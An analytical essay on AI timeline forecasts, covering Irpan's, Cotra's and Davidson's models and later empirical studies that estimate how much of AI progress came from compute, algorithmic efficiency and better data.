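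Cotra's argument is also about tools, but it is stronger than Irpan's. He had expected assistants to save programmers time on the way to AGI. Cotra redefined the goal so that a good enough research assistant would itself be the transformative system, or would at least make it imminent. Her reasoning does not rely on code libraries or shared models, the other tools on Irpan's list.

The tenfold speedup depends on researchers' labour being the bottleneck in AI research. One reader doubted this in a comment on the revision, since recent gains on two major benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques combined with massive compute. "Even if you remove the humans entirely," the reader wrote, the computers "still only go as far as they go." If half of a project's time goes on people's work and half on waiting for training runs, making the people ten times as fast makes the project only 1.8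 times as fast, and Cotra's ten years become five and a half rather than one. To get down to one year, she would need AI developers that also get more out of each experiment.

Her other reasons mattered less. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and she had given an 80% chance that scaling it up would be enough for transformative AI at some large but not astronomical amount of compute. AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how many operations a dollar bought in 2020. At her assumed rates, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.4 a year, that correction alone equals two and a half years of growth.

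On the other hand, she wrote in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that she was somewhat surprised companies had not done more to commercialise language models.

The Chinchilla rule also pushed Cotra's forecast towards later dates. Bio Anchors assumed that training data grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large needs about 40 times the data. Under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, it needs 100 times the data. Because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, more data per parameter meant more compute. Some readers found it odd that this discovery would delay anything. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to use a given amount of compute, and developers could still use the old one. The objection is sound if what matters is the loss a model reaches, and fails only if AGI needs a model of about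 the brain's size, which nobody has shown.

### Davidson's model: tools inside a compute forecast

In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included AI's contribution to research in the calculation. His model calculates effective compute much as Bio Anchors did, by multiplying software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent. Cotra had projected each trend as a fixed curve, but in Davidson's model the trends depend on how much money, labour and computing power go into research, and AI systems supply a growing share of the labour.

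*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of his model, centers on the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio of the effective compute needed for AGI to the effective compute needed for an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess for this ratio was 10,000. If effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, crossing the gap would take about seven years, and AI systems would be doing at least a fifth of the work, including research, throughout that period.

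In Davidson's model, two feedback loops make general AI arrive sooner. Impressive demonstrations persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, a moment that Astral Codex Ten's review calls "wakeup". AI systems also speed up research directly, starting with coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex. The model therefore addresses the problem of a constant *a*, the yearly growth in efficiency, by letting *a* rise as the systems improve.

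The strength of the second loop depends on the returns to research. Davidson assumed that each doubling of the inputs to software research gives 1.25 doublings of software quality. If inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, software improves by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of quality then arrives sooner than the last if returns are above 1, but if they are below 1, the process slows down unless people keep adding chips.

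Compared with Bio Anchors, the model brought the median date forward by ten years, from 2053 to 2043. Its estimate of how much compute AGI needs came mostly from Bio Anchors, as a referee points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, so it was not an independent check on that figure. In the model, most of the explosive growth comes after full automation. When John Crox reran it in 2025 with newer data, AI systems began contributing substantially to research only about a year before AGI. An AI research assistant could therefore transform what happens after AGI but have much less effect on when AGI arrives.

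### Irpan's revision of 2024

In January 2024 Irpan raised the near end of his forecast and left the rest alone:

| Probability that AGI has arrived | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan raised his probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds, the same factor as in Cotra's revision. Her median moved by ten years, but his stayed at 2045, so his chance of arrival between 2035 and 2045 fell from 40% to 25%. If AGI has not arrived by 2035, its chance of arriving in the following decade is about 33% under his new forecast, compared with 44% under the old one.

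That pattern reflects his new view that either scaling is enough, in which case AGI will not take long, or it is not, and researchers need ideas far from current methods, which will take a while. The evidence since 2020 had made the first possibility more likely. Cotra's revised forecast had a similar shape, with the probability of transformative AI rising by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by one point a year over the following decade. She explained that spending on training could not keep growing so fast for long, so progress would slow if the boom did not produce transformative AI.

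Irpan raised his guess for compute's share of progress from 65% to 80%. In 2020 he had thought it unlikely that a popular product would pay for ever larger models, but this had largely happened with ChatGPT and its competitors. He had also underestimated next-word prediction. He had expected it to be very hard to make a model trained this way act on a user's intentions, but fine-tuning on instructions and good responses was nearly enough.

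He saw no advances in unsupervised learning algorithms large enough to affect his timeline, and wrote that progress there "feels compute driven to me". Tools had not surprised him much either, although he had not foreseen how many more people would contribute research ideas as AI became popular. Better scaling laws did not change his forecast. He guessed that Chinchilla's main effect was to make models smaller and cheaper to run, which made products faster.

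He also described his earlier reasoning differently. He now wrote that he had shifted in 2020 mostly because the scaling hypothesis had gained real support, but his 2020 post had given at least as much space to unsupervised learning and tools.

His evidence doesn't contradict the 2020 argument about labels. Self-supervised methods were still, in his words, the "dark matter" behind every large language model, and the best way to turn compute and data into capability. But he no longer had a reason to expect further gains from inventing better versions of them. Removing the need for labels was a single change that let models benefit from more compute, and the visible progress after that came from adding compute.

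The 80% figure is therefore less informative than it appears. Compute and methods were both necessary, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 using only labelled text on 2024's computers, or using its actual methods on 2010's computers. A share describes which of the two was growing faster over some period, and Irpan thought compute grew faster from 2020 to 2024.

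The argument about tools had justified only the one correction Irpan made in 2020, but the argument about labels could matter again because data looked like the next bottleneck. He expected models to generate much of their own training data, which would again make progress depend on compute rather than people's time.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

By 2026 many forecasters expected AGI well before 2050, and Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) why Cotra's report had come out so much later. He thought its general approach had held up. Progress had come from compute, spending had grown roughly as she expected, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. Using Crox's report card on Davidson's model, which compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data, he blamed mainly one number:

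| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Actual training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Part of the growth in actual compute that the forecasts missed came from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. Over six years, progress of 1.3 a year makes training about 5 times as efficient, while progress of 3.0 makes it about 730 times as efficient. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, the wait depends on the growth rate as follows:

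| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both forecast rates | 3.6 times | 10.8 years |
| Only actual compute corrected | 4.7 times | 9.0 years |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 6.5 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 5.8 years |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes more than four of the five years, which supports Alexander's claim that this correction would have brought the forecast very close.

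Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image networks released between 2012 and 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The last needed 44 times fewer operations than the first. On that trend, the number needed halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

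Cotra then lowered the rate for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but they can't yet measure progress on a transformative model because none exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander thinks the original rate underestimated progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

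Using the measured 1.7 without adjustment would have shortened the 10.8 years to about nine, so the larger problem was the source. There was hardly any other source in 2020, but there were more by August 2022. A reader of Cotra's revision asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, since newer data suggested a doubling every year.

Some of Alexander's figures should be treated with caution, because he gives 3.6 as both the forecast growth in effective compute and the measured growth in actual compute. Crox's report card puts growth in effective compute at about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 times a year in the later estimate. Cotra's long-run assumptions, multiplied together, give about 2.4, which is much closer to Crox's 2.5 than to Alexander's 3.6. With Crox's figures, the time needed for a millionfold increase falls from 15.1 years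 to 5.6, so the forecast error was larger than Alexander's figures imply. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the growth that the forecast missed in Alexander's figures but only a little over half in Crox's, and faster growth in compute accounts for the rest.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. But those numbers alone only moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. From a central figure of 2.5%, he calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 effective operations instead of 10^36, a 5,000-fold reduction. Crox called this change more debatable than the first and said the share of tasks was hard to establish empirically. The agreement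 between his date and other recent forecasts is therefore weaker evidence for the compute-driven method than Alexander suggests.

The rate of 3.0 is also uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models. Later estimates range from 1.6 a year in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* to between 16 and 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures something broader. At 1.6, with actual compute growing 3.6 times a year, the millionfold increase would take 7.9 years, and Cotra's 1.3 would be only modestly too low.

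Another commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem that correcting the rate makes worse, and Alexander repeated it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far machine learning lagged behind the brain in 2020, Cotra had compared human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons did not depend on the state of machine learning and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, moving the starting date by 20 years changes the compute requirement by a factor of 190. If they improve by a factor of 3.0 a year, it changes the requirement by a factor of 3.5 billion.

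All these comparisons are between Bio Anchors and newer forecasts, because AGI under Irpan's definition has not arrived. The growth rates can be checked against data, but the estimated compute requirement, which spans many orders of magnitude, still can't be.

### Was the method at fault?

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He did not believe that the brain's computation was a guide to what an AI would need, and he expected that if the current paradigm was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new one long before then. Alexander answers that the new paradigm has not appeared, but that Yudkowsky was still right to conclude that AGI would come sooner than Bio Anchors implied. This would happen either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and the first seems to be happening.

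A reply to Alexander on LessWrong gives Yudkowsky more credit. Its writer accepts that people can often estimate an unknown number by multiplying several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to reality, and the writer saw the nematodes as a warning that Cotra's method could produce a number with no such connection. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. This did not reassure the writer, because a process that produces absurd extremes may also have produced a bad middle estimate.

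The reply also argues that the paradigm did change. Since 2024, models have improved by working longer on each problem, which uses compute after training rather than during it. The writer estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. If so, some of the recent speedup came from a quantity that Cotra's model did not include. Alexander agrees that she was not measuring it but thinks its effect is small compared with the many factors of ten in the forecast. A commenter on the reply similarly argued that extra compute at the time of use soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot keep growing the way training compute did.

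The objection about the middle anchor seems to me too strong where it concerns the rates.

Anyone can check the trends in price, spending and algorithmic progress, and better data can correct Cotra's errors about them. The objection is much stronger against her estimate of the compute requirement, because no data exist to reveal an error.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued more narrowly that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. If she had used a range of 1.3 to 3.0 for algorithmic progress, the wait for a millionfold increase would have ranged from 10.8 years down to 6.5, and early dates would have received more weight. Her model instead gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the date that Alexander takes as today's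 median forecast.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely determined Cotra's conclusion in advance, without any intent to deceive. On this view, if she had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events. None of the revision's main changes was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, so the model clearly had other settings that could move the date.

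Alexander replied that he believed this charge less after looking into the details. Only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, so Cotra had little freedom in choosing that rate, and most of her other assumptions turned out about right. These points defend her choice of rates but not her choice of anchors and their weights, which were matters of judgement.

In a discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant with some inside knowledge agrees that a median of about 30 years, which is what Bio Anchors found, was a fair description of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020. But the participant also recalls that none of the organisation's other reports gave that figure. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that she faced pressure both to keep her forecast, because a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, and to shorten it, because most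 of the people around her already expected AI to arrive soon.

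## 2020 to 2026: measuring what came from compute, algorithms and data

Bio Anchors got the rate of algorithmic progress wrong, and that rate is still uncertain. It determines how much of past progress came from compute and how much from better methods. In 2020, Irpan attributed 65% to compute and 35% to better methods.

### Dividing up a product

Compute and efficiency multiply, so it isn't obvious what a percentage of the result could mean. Suppose compute grows 100-fold and efficiency 10-fold. Effective compute then grows 1,000-fold, and without either factor most of that growth disappears. Logarithms allow a division because they turn multiplication into addition. Compute supplied two of the three factors of ten, so its share is two thirds. In general,

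compute's share = log G / (log G + log A)

where G is the growth in compute and A is the growth in efficiency over the same period.

This formula gives the 62% share for compute that is so close to Irpan's guess. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of seven factors of ten in compute and a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is 4.34 factors of ten. Compute's share is therefore 7/(7 + 4.34), or 62%, which leaves 38% for algorithms. The 22,000 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives it for 2014 to 2023 and compares it with a millionfold growth in compute. Those figures make the shares 58% and 42%, which fit Irpan's guess less well.

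Three months before Irpan's post, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. On a log scale, compute accounts for 80% of the combined growth, the same share Irpan settled on in 2024.

### Image classifiers and text

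The 25-fold gain came from the comparison with AlexNet that Cotra later used, which reached 44-fold by 2019. The result depends on the target accuracy. AlexNet got within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that changing the target had a much larger effect. At 60% accuracy, the compute required halved every 7.7 months, roughly a threefold gain per year. At 88%, close to the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about a 250,000-fold gain per year.

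Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated algorithmic progress because it counts savings in compute only after a system has first reached the target performance. They guessed that scaling up DeepMind's earlier game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. Nobody would run that experiment, so the data doesn't include this saving.

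For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used statistics instead of retraining old models. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and scores on standard collections of text. They then took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token become more valuable as time passed:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

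Here Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress that best fit the data. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

The data can't cleanly separate the effect of new methods from that of larger training runs, because researchers adopted both at the same time. The 22,000-fold compute saving is extrapolated from the yearly rate, and no pair of models in the collection shows a saving close to that. The fit also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so the estimate for "algorithms" includes both.

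They also divided the credit a second way. They took an old model and a new one, changed one factor at a time from its old value to its new one, and averaged each factor's effect on the prediction error over every possible order of changes. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Compute got only 58% under the logarithmic method because that method divides the growth in resources, while this one divides the fall in error. Anyone giving a split like Irpan's therefore needs to say what is being divided, even when everyone agrees on the data.

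### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss on old text collections is a poor measure of the abilities people now care about. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, and assumed that a model's result rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the test's difficulty. This puts tests on one scale if some of the same models have taken them, even if one test is far too hard for early models and another far too easy for recent ones.

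They related capability to training compute F by

capability = k × ln F + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k without interference from new methods, they used Meta's LLaMA models, whose members within each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

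Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The estimate is 4× a year using k from LLaMA 2 alone and 20× using k from LLaMA 3.1, and each generation supplied only four models. Including the statistical error, Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× a year.

MIRI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. At the median slope, the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average with subjective weights gives a factor of about 60. These figures measure "catch-up" progress, the rate at which developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. They include gains from training after the pretraining stage, which the 2024 study left out.

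A trend estimated from so few points can be badly wrong. Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical studies, gives an example in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

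| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 for the next year |
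| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Policy documents cite different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that efficiency improves roughly 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times. The safety report also estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year. At that rate, compute accounts for 62% of yearly progress if efficiency improves 2.7 times a year, 41% if it improves 10 times and 28% if it improves 60 times. The estimates are therefore too far apart to show whether compute contributed more than half of the progress.

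### A bias with an unknown direction

The 2024 study assumed that methods improve at the same steady rate for every developer. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

If a developer with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest dataset, and so doesn't collect a larger one, models trained on modest datasets will look surprisingly good. A statistical fit will then underestimate how much data helps. Some of the improvement that came from data will appear in the fit as improvement over time, so algorithmic progress will look faster than it was. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, the fit will overestimate how much data helps and algorithmic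 progress will look too slow.

Whitfill found a hint that the first case applies. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed methods, but about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole 2.7-fold yearly gain, the gain would be only about 12% a year (2.7^(1/9) = 1.12).

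Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a moderate negative correlation between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 93%, and an equally strong positive one produced 16.5%. One remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher sets how much compute each method gets, so that the allocation doesn't depend on the developer's strategy.

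### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on eight graphics processors over three days. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that uses slopes to update the weights), with an older version. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

Most single changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and different schedules for the size of the training steps made almost no difference. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, cut it 7.9-fold, which is less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying that by published estimates for changes the experiments did not test gives a total of about 76. Those estimates are 2 for "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only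 part of the network, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The historical estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

To find out whether the gap depends on scale, they trained three families of models in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One was the modern transformer, another was a "retro" transformer with four components returned to early versions, and the last was an LSTM. In each family the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 followed

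L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM's exponent is smaller, so the compute it needs to match a transformer trained with C operations grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

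The other change whose value depends on scale is the move from the data rule of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, assuming that developers really had followed each rule in turn. They then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
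|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under the older data rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Older data rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and both help far less in small models. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware improving at the traditional rate. The reconstructed gain is still smaller than the 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5. Data selection, unlisted small innovations and errors in the exponents could all explain the difference.

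### How far the results stretch

The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The total gain then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if they hold the curve in place at 10^16 operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they leave the rest of the fit unchanged. The same two changes account for most of the gain in every case.

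An earlier version of the paper had a total above 20,000 at 10^23 operations. Ho described that version as "heroically extrapolating" and pointed out that dependence on scale might change with scale. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap.

The main idea is still plausible, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had allowed for it in their 2024 study. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, but added that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

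*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as established and gives an extreme model of it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T grows too. The usual model, capability = A × T, has no such limit. The difference matters most for forecasts in which AI systems improve algorithms faster than anyone can build computers.

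The choice of baseline model also matters for ordinary forecasts, because it changes the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design use more compute each year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Relative to a plain transformer, their efficiency advantage stays at a factor of two.

Suppose again that AGI needs a million times today's effective compute and that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. A forecaster who adds a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gets a wait of 5.5 years. But today's systems are already transformers, so any part of that gain that reflects the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't apply. With no efficiency gain, the wait is 9.8 years.

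### The case for data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such fast progress. A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would mean a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Yet the two models are fairly similar in design.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) offers the simplest explanation, that the data improved. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which matches what the tests measure. He expects that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He bases this argument on experience in the field and admits that he presents no detailed evidence.

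Some of this better data comes from the kind of human labour that unlabelled text had seemed to make unnecessary. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, as far as he could tell mostly from large AI developers. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions with worked answers, and other workers build copies of websites in which models can practise. Millidge sees this as a reason to expect AGI slightly later, because if models need experts to cover every skill, they still lack some central ability to learn. That would partly bring back the label problem of 2015, though these labels are used on top of a pretrained model and each one has a much larger effect.

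Millidge also proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran roughly this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, while moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

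The joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so they overlap considerably when measured as compute savings. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Both can be true because equal differences in score needn't correspond to equal compute savings.

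Different tests could have reversed some of the results. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the 2019 dataset, probably because the tests consist mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

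The experiment could show the value of the newer datasets' cleaner text, but it was too small to show much of the value of their larger size. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 450 million parameters would use all of them once, in about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. The largest runs in the experiment used less than half as many operations.

Ho thinks both better data and dependence on scale play a part. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can greatly reduce the compute needed. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But some studies excluded distilled models and still found fast progress, so Ho isn't sure distillation explains enough of it. Dependence on scale doesn't easily explain why models improved during 2025 without much growth in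 training compute.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

In February 2026 the researcher Steve Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, tried to sort the changes by kind. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses five categories:

| Kind of change | Example | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | New optimisers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and its proper tuning |
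| Handling longer texts | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | FlashAttention | Perhaps 3-fold to 20-fold, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers, distillation | Large for tests, but he has no figure |
| New abilities | Training on human ratings, long reasoning | Efficiency is the wrong measure |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, far below the headline estimates. Byrnes argues that the 2024 study got a higher rate partly by counting the transformer's growing advantage as new progress every year. He also thinks some developers count the same gain under both compute and algorithms. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and better programming brings it back to 60%, the company may report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Multiplying that by the growth in chips counts the improvement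 twice.

As a check, Byrnes split the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for fitting the program to the hardware and 8 for data, though the division between learning methods and data is a guess. Those two factors multiply to 40, while the published operation counts for Karpathy's run imply about 21. Uncertainty about GPT-2's training is more than large enough to explain the difference.

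Most replies were about what the experiments had left out. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credited with a twofold gain. A member of the Gundlach team answered that their paper and the 2024 study both stop in the first half of 2023, before most of these techniques appeared. That answer defends the paper's account of the past, but it also means the paper is less useful for forecasting. Another commenter pointed out that small experiments could easily miss gains that appear only in large models.

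The commenter who listed the techniques offered Gopher as a counterexample. On one test of common sense, it matched two families of models from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute, although it was two years older and followed the less efficient data rule. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither could rule out the other's explanation, because the models differ in both method and data.

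One reader questioned Byrnes's account of the 2024 study because the study's data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress, however much better the transformer was than the LSTM. The objection is sound in principle, but the reader conceded that date and compute rise so closely together in the data that the results are very noisy.

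Another reader thought that algorithms and data could not be cleanly separated. Training on problems with checkable answers needs a supply of problems, but those problems were useless until somebody invented the training method. When a program learns by playing against itself, the algorithm produces the data. In such cases, there is no clear answer to which of the two caused more of the progress.

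### The missing comparison with labelled data

None of these studies measures the switch from labelled to unlabelled data. Hernandez and Brown compared classifiers that all learned from ImageNet's labels. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model to predict the next token of web text, and Patel and Han changed the text but not the kind of learning. The estimates for language models start from models that already learned by prediction.

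The gain from switching to unsupervised learning may not be expressible as a multiple of compute. Such a multiple exists only if the old method could reach the same result with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that when a method stops improving, the compute it would need becomes effectively infinite. A fixed supply of labels would have this effect on supervised learning.

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues illustrates how a shortage of labelled data could limit the gains from compute. Suppose, for illustration, that labelled data followed the same formula and people had produced a billion labelled tokens. With the published constants, the penalty for finite data would be 410.7/(10^9)^0.28, or 1.24. Added to the unavoidable loss of 1.69, this gives a floor of 2.93 that no increase in model size or compute could lower. A model with unlimited text would reach 2.93 after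 about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a 20,000th of GPT-3's training compute, and would keep improving with more.

Patel and Han similarly argue that model design probably helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than by saving compute at a given size. Self-supervised pretraining plausibly made larger amounts of data usable. If so, the progress since 2020 depended on unsupervised learning and compute together, because the growth in compute would have achieved much less if every example had needed a label. Irpan's two reasons for moving his forecast would then overlap, and a forecaster who already projects the returns to compute from models like GPT-3 shouldn't add a separate allowance for learning without labels.

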